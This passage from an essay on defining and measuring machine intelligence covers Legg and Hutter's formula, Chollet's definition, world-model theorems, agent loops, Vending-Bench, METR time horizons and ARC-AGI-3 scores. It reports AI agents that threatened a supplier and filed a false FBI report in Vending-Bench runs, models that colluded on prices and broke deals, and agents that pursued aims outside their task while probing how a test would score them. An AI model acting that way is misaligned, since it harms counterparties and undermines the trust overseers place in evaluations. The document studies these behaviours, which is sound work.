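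Legg and Hutter knew that which of two systems ranks higher could depend on the reference machine. They expected the choice between simple machines to matter little for highly intelligent systems, and suggested limiting the machine's complexity. In an earlier, shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), they warned that the choice could matter a good deal for systems simpler than the machine itself. Leike and Hutter agree that their own bad machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to allow only machines that a standard machine can imitate with a short program, but then somebody has to choose the standard machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) still described the choice of reference machine as a big open question.

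This is a serious problem for anyone who wants the formula to settle whether answerers or planners are more intelligent. A system that does at least as well as another in every environment, and better in some, scores higher whichever reference machine is used. But answerers and planners each do better in some environments, so which scores higher can depend on the choice of reference machine, which has nothing to do with either system.

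### Calculating the score

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, even with a fixed reference machine. Finding K would mean checking which short programs describe the environment, but some of those programs run forever without giving a result, and no general method can identify them in advance.

Legg and Hutter reply that a definition is different from a test. Randomness has the same problem, since nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If we defined randomness as passing some list of tests, somebody could construct a sequence that follows an obvious rule but passes them all. They argue that it is better to define the ideal and then look for ways to approximate it. One could generate environments at random and use a different measure of complexity that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. Legg and Joel Veness published an approximation of the intelligence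 measure in 2013.

This reply works against the complaint that Υ isn't computable. But an approximation still needs a reference machine, so the problem of choosing one remains.

### Goals that come from outside

In the formula, an agent gets its reward from the environment. Legg and Hutter admit that this is a simplification, because the pain of touching something hot arises inside a person. But if an agent controlled its own reward, its best strategy would be to give itself the maximum and ignore everything else, which they compare to taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets what happens and rewards the agent accordingly.

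Even then, the agent wouldn't choose its own goals. A shop manager who took up local history would get a lower score if the hobby reduced her sales. Robert Sternberg, one of the ten psychologists, had defined intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life", and pointed out that people have different goals. The formula measures this skill only for goals the agent is given.

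This is a bigger problem for people who think intelligence requires setting one's own goals than for people who think finishing assigned tasks is enough. Agents do score higher under the formula if they find useful subgoals, such as climbing the slide or looking for a second supplier, because these lead to more reward.

### Skill and how a system acquired it

Suppose a task has ten rounds, each worth 0.1. One system's designers built in the right method, so it scores 1. Another system starts with no knowledge, works out the method in two rounds and scores 0.8. The second system seems to have done more of the thinking, even though it scores lower.

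The AI researcher François Chollet made this objection to measuring intelligence by skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that unlimited built-in knowledge or experience can produce a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but can barely cope with anything new. He defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill across a range of tasks, taking into account what the system started with, how much experience it had and how far it had to generalise. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) summarises the idea roughly as

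intelligence = speed of acquiring skill / (experience + prior knowledge + built-in structure)

Legg and Hutter partly agree. They wrote that dealing with a difficult problem immediately "is a matter of experience, rather than intelligence". Their formula favours fast learners because rewards lost while learning reduce the score. They could add that no designer can prepare a system for every environment, so a system that does well in a very wide range of environments must be able to learn.

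A big enough table can score well without learning, though. Leike and Hutter point out that a table storing the best agent's actions for enough of the first steps can get as close to that agent's score as one likes, because later rewards count for very little. This is the action table based on Block's machine again. Legg and Hutter knew of Block's argument and replied that they "simply do not care" whether a system uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table, as long as it works. They also give no extra credit for compactness. They say a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent just because it had a smaller brain.

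So Υ measures how well a policy performs, regardless of how the policy works. People who think Block's machine is unintelligent should therefore reject Υ as a complete definition of intelligence, even if they think it is a useful measure.

Chollet's definition excludes the table because the table contains an enormous amount of prior knowledge. But a speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), while accepting that learning efficiently shows intelligence, doubts that this is all we mean by the word. A doctor who needed many years to become excellent at diagnosis still seems to be using intelligence when she makes a difficult one. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the definition may become too narrow in practice if researchers test it only with one class of abstract puzzles, as in the ARC tests.

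Chollet's definition also doesn't favour either side in the dispute about goals, since a system might quickly learn to answer a new type of question or to carry out a new type of errand. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the definition doesn't depend on whether a system sets its own goals and leaves open whether doing tasks on request is enough. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, combines the two approaches, taking general intelligence to be the capacity to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. An oracle could have at least some of that capacity.

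### What an agent that reaches many goals must contain

Reaching many goals also requires some of the knowledge needed to answer questions well. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this claim. In its theorem, a "world model" is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) warns that people use the term for many different things, including programs that generate video.

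The theorem is about a system that receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. A goal can have several steps, and it can offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine in ten steps or else find an engineer and tell her that it is broken. Let n be the largest number of steps in the goals that the agent can handle. Let δ be its failure rate compared with the best possible agent, so that an agent with δ = 0.5 reaches each goal at least half as often as the best one would. If P is the true probability that an action has a certain result, one can recover an estimate of P from the agent's choices, with

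error ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with probability 0.5, a perfect agent that can handle 51-step goals gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true value. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best gives the same accuracy if it can handle 101-step goals.

The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two ways of reaching a goal. Suppose we want to know how often a supplier delivers on time. The agent reaches its goal if it presses a green button and at most 30 of its next 100 orders then arrive on time, or if it presses a red button and more than 30 do. A capable agent presses the button that gives it the better chance. We then replace 30 with other numbers. If the agent switches from red to green at about 70, we can infer that the supplier is on time roughly 70% of the time, even though the agent never stated this probability.

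Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on trained agents in a random artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They present the result as a challenge to Brooks's view that a robot can do without a model because it can always look at the world again. A robot like Herbert could still collect cans this way. But under the theorem's assumptions, a robot could reach a wide range of long-term goals only if its policy contained the information in a model, whether or not anybody had built one into it.

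The assumptions are quite strong. The agent can see the complete state of its environment, there are finitely many states, the rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A real shop meets none of these conditions well. For example, its manager can't see what customers are thinking and may be unable to reopen after a bankruptcy. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information to build a model.

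The theorem supports a link from pursuing goals to answering questions. If an agent can reach many goals of many steps, somebody who can query its policy could use it to answer questions about what its actions would lead to. But there are several limits on what we could learn from such an agent:

- It may know little about rare events. If something happens 1% of the time, the estimate from a perfect agent with 51-step goals can be off by about 2 percentage points, so the agent might treat the event as impossible.
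- It may not know about causes. If two things always change together, an agent can predict both without knowing which one affects the other.
- It may be unable to answer anything itself. The theorem shows that its policy contains the information, not that the agent uses a model to plan or understands what it does. A large enough table of actions would also contain a world model in this sense.

The theorem doesn't apply to goals that take only one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at reaching such goals without its choices revealing how likely each outcome is. For example, someone may know that the left-hand door is more likely to be unlocked than the right without knowing whether the chance is 20% or 90%. Success at one-step goals is therefore weaker evidence of a world model than success at long-term goals, although an oracle that could state the probabilities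 correctly when asked would provide much more direct evidence.

Having a good world model doesn't guarantee that a system can pursue goals. Richens and colleagues mention that an agent may have learned such a model and still fail because it plans badly. Knowing the rules of Go, for example, doesn't make someone a good player. A model also doesn't include a goal, so an oracle could know exactly what every action in the shop would lead to without preferring any result.

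## One language model used to answer and used to act

Language models let us study the step from knowing to acting in real machines, because engineers use the same model to answer questions and to carry out tasks.

### The agent loop on one task

Suppose a shop owner types, "Get 40 candles on the shelf by Friday for less than $200." An agent loop would handle this roughly as follows:

1. The program puts the goal, a list of tools and the history so far into one text, and sends it to the model. At first the history is empty.
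2. The model continues the text with an action, such as a command to check the stockroom.
3. The program carries out the command and gets a result, which is that six candles are left.
4. The program adds the command and the result to the history, and calls the model again with the longer text.
5. The model writes an email that orders 34 candles from the usual supplier, and the program sends it.
6. The supplier replies that it has no candles until next month. The program adds this to the history, and the model writes to a second supplier.
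7. The loop continues until the model writes that the task is finished, or until the program reaches some limit on the number of calls.

The model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training fixed, are the same at every call in the loop and when somebody simply asks, "My supplier has no candles until next month. What should I do?" The model would probably suggest trying another supplier. In the loop, a program then sends the email.

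The model itself retains nothing from one call to the next. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) calls it a stateless inference engine and describes an agent as such an engine inside a persistent loop that accumulates a history. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to rely on notes and photographs to guide his actions.

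### What a short program can add

The loop that turns a model that answers questions into an agent can be a few dozen lines of code. This seems to mean either that the intelligence was already in the model, or that agency belongs to the whole system of model, program, tools and history.

Both can be true. The model that suggests a second supplier in a chat has done most of the reasoning the errand requires. But the model alone doesn't order anything, and it needs the history to detect that the first order failed.

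This is awkward for the goal criterion. If the model is intelligent only inside the loop, it becomes intelligent when somebody starts a program that forwards its emails. That is as hard to believe as the claim that a timer made an oracle intelligent. A defender of the criterion can reply that the model had the capacity to pursue goals all along. This is more plausible, but it means that a system that only ever answers questions can count as intelligent, as long as it could pursue goals if somebody put it in a loop.

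One weakness of this argument is that a short program can still do something important. The tones that helped patients with the Hotel Task, for example, were also simple.

The other weakness is that today's models are not trained only to answer. Their developers commonly train them on multi-step tasks and reward them for finishing. A short program may be enough only because this training has prepared the model for the loop, much as training with search prepared AlphaGo Zero's network to play well without search. So the loop shows that a model can be used in both ways, but not that someone could build an equally good agent from a system that had only learned to answer.

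In *A Diagnostic Framework for AI Agent Behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and Sun (2026) suggest a way to find out which part of a system a behaviour comes from. A behaviour that persists when researchers change the role, goal and rules around the model probably comes from the model, while one that changes with them probably comes from the surroundings. They treat a single reply as evidence about the model, but count it as agent behaviour only when it is part of a task or interaction that unfolds over time.

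### How errors add up over many steps

A model that gives excellent answers can still be a poor agent, because a long task gives it many chances to go wrong. If every step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task, then

P(all n steps succeed) = pⁿ

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
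| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A modest improvement in a model's answers can turn an unreliable agent into a useful one. Models that are right 99% and 99.9% of the time get nearly the same mark in an exam, but on a task that requires 100 correct steps in a row, the first will usually fail and the second will usually succeed.

Barandiaran and Almendros give the example of baking a cake, where a model that plans and follows the recipe with 98% accuracy could still put a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a 20-step recipe would work about two times in three. They point out that errors matter less in a chat, because the person can ignore a wrong answer or steer the conversation back on course.

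The formula leaves out several things, most importantly the agent's ability to recover from errors. If an agent makes an error at one step in a hundred but notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, only one step in a thousand leaves lasting damage. Its chance of finishing 100 steps then rises from 37% to 90%, although it makes as many errors as before. Many errors also do no harm, such as a spelling mistake in the email ordering the candles.

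Errors are not independent either. An agent that wrongly concludes that a delivery has arrived may then take fifty wrong steps, each of which would be sensible if the delivery had arrived. In that case the average error rate is a poor guide to how often a run goes well, because the errors are concentrated in a few bad runs.

The formula doesn't refer to goals. It applies equally to a 100-line proof, which is a single answer to a single question. So a model may fail at a long task only because its answers aren't reliable enough, and a supporter of the answering criterion can accept that. Stronger evidence against the criterion would be a model that can do each step when asked but doesn't do it as part of a larger task.

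### Whether models use the abilities they have

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, looked for failures of this kind. They define goal-directedness as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

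A score of 1 means the system does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A weak system can therefore score 1.

The tasks use imaginary blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A model can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10% on average, so a block of 8 centimetres might come out as 7.2 or 8.8. Averaging 16 measurements reduces the typical error from 0.8 to 0.2 centimetres. In the simplest task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The researchers scored it in four steps:

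1. They asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded how far off it was.
2. They simulated 10,000 builders who made errors of that size and always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. The average tower shows what the model could achieve with full use of its ability.
3. They let the model build a tower itself.
4. They compared its tower with the simulated ones and with towers of two random blocks.

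Suppose, using made-up numbers, that random towers average 15 centimetres, the simulated builders reach 17 and the model reaches 16.2. The model's goal-directedness is then (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.6.

In a second task, the model was given the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while a random action replaced one in five of its own and the program sometimes interrupted with an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combined all of this with measuring the blocks. The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025.

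Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities, even with five blocks or fewer. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor tower from the single measurements. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a tower when told which one to build, but did no better than other models when it also had to work that out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a score of 1.

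The length of the text the models had to read didn't explain the drop. Telling one of the models to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to close the gap. The models also ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something fairly stable in each model.

Gemini's note about measuring again resembles the frontal patient who can recite the rule about switching jobs and still carries on with her sums, but the cause may be quite different. Developers often train models to answer briefly and finish promptly, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that such aims could compete with the goal in the prompt. They measured only how far a model pursued the goal they had given it, so a model that tended not to measure a block 16 times might have been pursuing a different goal competently.

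The study also covers only one artificial world and models that are now old. It left out models that reason at length before replying, because they often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them. Still, it shows that a machine, like a person, can do a thing well on request but fail to do it as well when a larger goal calls for it. It doesn't show that using abilities in pursuit of a goal is part of intelligence, since its measure deliberately separates the use of abilities from the abilities themselves.

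### Running a vending machine

A tower of blocks takes at most about a hundred steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave models a simulated business that could go on for 2,000 messages. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, which later opened Luna's shop.

Each model started with $500 and had to pay $2 a day for its vending machine. It found wholesalers through a search engine and ordered by email, and another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies. A second agent played the person who filled the machine, collected the cash and changed the prices. Sales fell when prices were too high, and also varied with the weather and the day of the week. The model was given only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, but it could keep notes. Its score was its net worth at the end, averaged over five runs.

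All the models ran in the same basic loop, so the loop can't explain the differences in their results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with $2,218 on average, while Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model from the same company, finished with $373. One person who had never seen the task worked on it for five hours and finished with $844. In its best run, Sonnet tracked how fast each product sold and identified a rise in sales at weekends, which the human player missed.

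But every model also had runs that went badly wrong, and Sonnet's worst ended without a single sale. The trouble usually began with a small mistake. A supplier gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that day the model treated the goods as already there, although they might arrive later in the day. It told the second agent to fill the machine, and the second agent reported an error. A person would probably have waited for the delivery notice or checked again in the afternoon. The models often went off in some other direction:

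- Sonnet declared the business closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and reported this to the FBI as a financial crime.
- Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and sent him daily threats, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.
- OpenAI's o3-mini began to write that it would use a tool instead of using it, and did nothing else for about 1,300 messages.

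The damage in these runs came from one false conclusion that the model didn't go back and check. It doesn't look like the result of independent errors adding up. Sonnet's report to the FBI would even make some sense if the business had closed and somebody kept taking its money.

Running out of memory doesn't seem to be the cause either. Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its history reached the limit, so the growing length of the text can't have been the only problem. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini a longer memory, it did worse.

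Whenever a model replied without using a tool, the program prompted it to continue its mission. This reminder resembles the tones in the Hotel Task, but it mostly failed. A tone is enough for someone who still has a good plan but has lost track of it, whereas Sonnet had concluded that there was no business left to run. After hundreds of reminders, Gemini 2.0 Flash checked the date on an old email, worked out that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, and began to sell again. In such runs, the program rather than the model maintained the goal.

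Andon Labs has since made the test harder. *AutoVend* (2026) describes the original version with one vending machine, a second version, Vending-Bench 2, that lasts a simulated year, and the Arena, where several agents compete, each with its own machine. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* adds that the second version includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance in a recent contest, at $11,182. The models discussed prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it.

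Andon Labs estimates that a person with a strong strategy could make about $63,000 in a year on Vending-Bench 2, more than five times as much as Opus 5 made. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Opus 5 had rivals and nobody seems to have earned the $63,000. Even so, the best models can now keep a simulated business going for a year, though they probably run it much less profitably than a skilled person would. It's also hard to tell from a final balance why an agent did well or badly, as it was with the rent on Luna's shop.

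### How long a task a model can finish

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has the best-known measure of how long a task models can handle. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time that people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the estimate takes three steps:

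1. People with the right expertise do each task, and the researchers record how long they take.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times.
3. The researchers fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and read off where it crosses 50%.

In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth, but the increase is still large. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then reached at least 16 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, so it is unknown how far the model's horizon extends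 beyond that.

A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours fails half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours, so the horizon doesn't show that the model can be trusted with them. The model itself may need far less time than a person. If the risk of failure were the same for every minute of human work, a model with a 50% horizon of 214 minutes would have an 80% horizon of only about 69 minutes. METR publishes both 50% and 80% horizons.

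The measure has two further limits as evidence in the dispute about goals. First, nearly all the tasks are software tasks with a definite end, so they test whether a model can finish an assigned task, not whether it can keep a goal through months of other work. Second, a model could reach a longer horizon by making fewer errors, recovering from them better or knowing more to begin with. The 2025 paper attributes the increase mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. If that is right, models have improved partly by getting better at changing their approach when something goes wrong, which is central to pursuing a goal over time.

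As with the house move, one could treat each setback as another question for the model, but the model has to notice the setback first. Vending-Bench shows how much can depend on whether it does.

### Four verdicts on the same systems

People who agree about what these systems do still disagree about whether they are intelligent and whether they are agents, partly because "agent" is defined in different ways. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) quotes OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which models direct their own processes and use of tools. In both definitions the user sets the goal, but philosophers often require more than this to call something an agent.

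Floridi (2023) argues that language models separate agency from intelligence because they act without being intelligent. Barandiaran and Almendros argue the reverse, calling the models collective intelligence without agency. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, rejects Floridi's claim that the models act without intelligence, but doubts that they are agents. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training by reward), argued in a 2025 interview that the models have no goal, so nothing makes one of their outputs better or worse than another.

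| | Intelligence | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Floridi | No | Yes, of a new kind |
| Barandiaran and Almendros | Yes, drawn from the people who wrote the texts | No, not autonomous agency |
| van Lier | Present at least in the user, so not absent from the act | Doubtful |
| Sutton | No, because it needs a goal | No |

Floridi's view depends on a very broad idea of agency. In earlier work, he and J. W. Sanders counted any system that starts a change in its environment as an agent, and van Lier quotes their remark that a person is no different from an earthquake in this respect. By that definition, agency without intelligence is nothing new. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent* describes a later lecture in which he speaks more narrowly of systems that solve problems and act effectively without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. This claim is more interesting,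 but it needs an argument that the reasoning is not genuine. In 2023 he could point to models that failed at simple mathematics and elementary logic, but that evidence is much weaker now that models win olympiad medals.

van Lier's own objection to Floridi is that a language model doesn't produce a meaningful text by itself. A person has to choose the prompt, check the result and ask for corrections, and that person understands what the text is for. She compares this to work in which a human supervises a machine, so that the two together form one collaborative agent. This describes a chat from 2023 quite well. It is less convincing for a system that runs a simulated business for a year, where nobody checks the emails. The person who wrote the first instruction was intelligent, but so is an owner who hires a manager, and we don't credit the owner with everything the manager works out.

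Van Lier adopts the philosopher Helen Steward's view that to be an agent is to have some things be "up to" you. An animal has to eat, but it settles when to eat, which way to go and how fast. Van Lier adds that an agent's behaviour follows stable patterns, but the agent can always depart from them. She asks whether language models can settle anything without a prompt, and whether they can choose not to respond.

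The agent loop partly answers the questions van Lier raises, which she mostly leaves unsettled. The shop's owner asked for candles but let the system choose which supplier to try. As for not responding, Sonnet refused to continue its mission and finally answered a reminder with an empty message, but that would be an odd basis for calling it an agent. Most language models pick their words partly at random, so they easily depart from a pattern, but adding randomness to a thermostat wouldn't make it more of an agent. Departures matter if they serve an end, as when the system tries another supplier because the first has run out. Van Lier's doubts were more reasonable about the chatbots of 2023 than they are about systems that work for long periods in a loop.

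Barandiaran and Almendros set a much higher standard. They require an agent to produce and maintain itself, to have norms that arise from its own need to survive, and to be the source of its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions. It makes its own membrane and chemistry, so some substances are good or bad for it, and it moves accordingly. A language model depends on people for its existence, and its developers choose what counts as an error. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that the loop helps the model partly meet the third condition, because the model's output changes what it responds to next.

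By this standard, the bacterium is an agent and a machine that runs a shop for a year is not. The standard may be a good way to distinguish living things, but it is little help in deciding whether a system pursues goals, in the sense of keeping to an aim while changing the means. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that language models with some extensions might soon count as autonomous agents if the term just means a system that efficiently completes a series of tasks. Their argument is more relevant to whether a system can set its own goals. A system with nothing at stake may have no reason of its own to want anything, though it isn't obvious that the reason has to be survival.

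If they are right on both counts, language models are counterexamples to the goal criterion. But they call this intelligence collective, because it comes from the large amount of human writing the models learned from. A defender of the criterion could say that the intelligence therefore belongs to the writers, who had goals. Yet a student who learned everything from books still uses her own intelligence when she solves a new problem. It is an open question whether anything could have learned to answer so well without many people who pursued goals and wrote about them.

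Sutton's objection most directly supports the view that intelligence requires pursuing goals. He argues that if a system only predicts what a person would say next, nothing in the world makes its output right or wrong for the system. That fits a model trained only on text, though the accuracy of its predictions is still a standard of a sort. His defenders can answer that predicting the next word accurately isn't an aim in the world, because predicting a text doesn't change it.

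The objection fits current models less well, because reinforcement learning gives them goals of a kind. Developers reward a model when raters like its reply, its program passes the tests or its answer to a mathematical problem is correct, and the training changes the model accordingly. These goals belong first to the developers, and once training ends, reward no longer changes the model's parameters. So one could still say, as Kenton and colleagues do of similar systems, that the agent is the model together with the process that trained it. Within a task, though, the instruction supplies another standard. If the shelf must have 40 candles on it by Friday, a system that reads "out of stock" and writes to someone else is treating the difference between success and failure as a reason to act.

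Sutton could insist that the system must care about the shelf in some deeper way. His claim would then be about where goals come from, not whether the system has any, and an employee who fills the shelf only because her manager told her to would not meet his requirement.

### Whether they act unprompted

A model does nothing until a program calls it, so in the strictest sense language models never act unprompted. Chen and colleagues accept this and still call them intelligent. But a program can call a model in a loop, so that one instruction from a person is followed by months of activity. In Vending-Bench, the model could keep working or wait until the next morning, when the program notified it of new sales and emails. This gave it some control over when it acted, and Foster counts deciding when to act as part of being an agent.

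Prompts of this kind don't obviously rule out autonomy. Hunger, alarm clocks and crying children prompt people all day, and nobody thinks a shopkeeper lacks initiative because she opens the door when somebody knocks. How much a prompt determines matters more than whether there is one. The model has more to decide when it is told "The supplier has no candles until next month" than when it is told "Write to another supplier."

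Even so, the models have had trouble taking initiative. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before. It often just waited for the next day, though it had an assigned goal and plenty of time. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and later ones are much more active.

Some agents are too active. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had pursued aims outside their task during a test in July. By METR's account, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Knowing that would help them get a high score, so this looks more like an assigned goal pursued too far than a self-set one, though it resembles the initiative that critics say is missing in that nobody had asked for it. The agents' behavior has more in common with Luna's mural, which nobody ordered but which served the shop, than with a manager who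 begins to collect old photographs of the street.

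## ARC-AGI-3 and behaviour when no goal is given

In the experiments with towers and vending machines, people told the model what to achieve. In ARC-AGI-3, a set of games released in March 2026, the player has to discover what counts as winning, so the games seem to test whether a system can act well without being given a goal.

### From completing a grid to playing a game

François Chollet published the first set of ARC puzzles in 2019, along with his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For example, the second grid in each pair might copy the first but change a hollow square to the colour of a nearby dot. The test-taker then gets a new grid with a hollow square and a red dot, and has to produce its partner. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format but requires more steps of reasoning. According to the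 ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds to solve a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from the second. In both sets, each puzzle is a question that the test-taker answers by producing a grid.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo key and a click. Nothing changes until the player makes a move, so quick reactions don't matter. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The foundation identifies them only by codes such as ls20, because a descriptive name might give away the goal.

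In ls20, the keys move a small block around a maze. A corner of the screen shows a pattern, and a box in the maze contains a similar one. When the block crosses a certain cell, the pattern in the corner changes, for example by turning. The player completes the level by entering the box when the two patterns match. Each move uses energy, and a player who runs out loses one of three lives. Nobody explains these rules, so the player has to notice that the pattern has changed, connect this with the cell she has just crossed, and guess that the box matters. The foundation calculates that someone who moved at random would win the first level once in 355 tries.

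The score depends on how many moves a system needs compared with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Only moves count, so a system can think for as long as it likes between them. For each level that it completes,

score = (human moves / system's moves)²

with a cap slightly above 1. The human figure is roughly the median for people who completed the level. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15.

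Suppose there are five levels and people need 20 moves on each. A system takes 20 moves on the first level, 40 on the second and 50 on the third, and then gets stuck. Its score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.16) / 15, or about 13%, although it finished three levels.

The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. The human figure for a level also leaves out everyone who failed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

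### The scores during 2026

Google announced in February 2026 that Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. A month later, no leading model reached 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gave the best score at launch as 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The launch scores compared models with the second-best of ten human players. In April the foundation published new scores based on a more typical player, which put Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 0.50%. A system that completed only the first level of every game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7%, so the models were doing badly almost from the start of the games.

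The scores then rose quickly, but they depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for all models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's own method of preserving earlier reasoning and summarising a long history.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
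|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the July scores and the 97.7% for Fable 5.2. It doesn't name the harness for that last figure, which was presumably the Provider Adapter. The Standard scores for October and November come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

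Astra needed few moves but a lot of computing. It used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run with the Provider Adapter at Astra's highest reasoning setting. Its best run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 a game. ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus a small bonus for finishing.

### What the low scores showed

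The March comparison between 84.6% on the puzzles and 0.50% on the games doesn't isolate the difference between answering questions and pursuing goals, because the scores belong to different models and only the games penalise every wasted move. Still, the models were much worse at the games than people were. They may have lacked a part of intelligence, or only a skill that practice could supply, or the harness may have held them back.

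There is good evidence that the official harness lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In July, OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest history once the total passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of a game has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 pictures would fit. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old history instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

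OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large effect of the same kind with Astra. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such settings because they are available to all customers and nobody designed them for these games.

The games' visual format may also have made them harder for models. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public games, with short strings in place of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose official score was 0.40% in April, needed 29 steps per level on these, while people needed 47. The copies aren't exact, since some of the original puzzles are essentially spatial. Still, when Gemini could read the game easily, it could discover rules and goals by acting.

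But a poor interface can't be the whole explanation, because the best score with a common, minimal harness rose from 0.50% to 81.2% in eight months. The foundation also describes a harness that Duke University researchers built with some of the public games in mind. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but the model scored 0% on another game with or without the harness.

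Memory may not belong to the interface, either. Astra scored 37 points lower when it had to decide for itself what to write down. Knowing what will matter later is an ability, and a system needs it to pursue a goal for months. Luna, for example, failed to remember its attendance policy.

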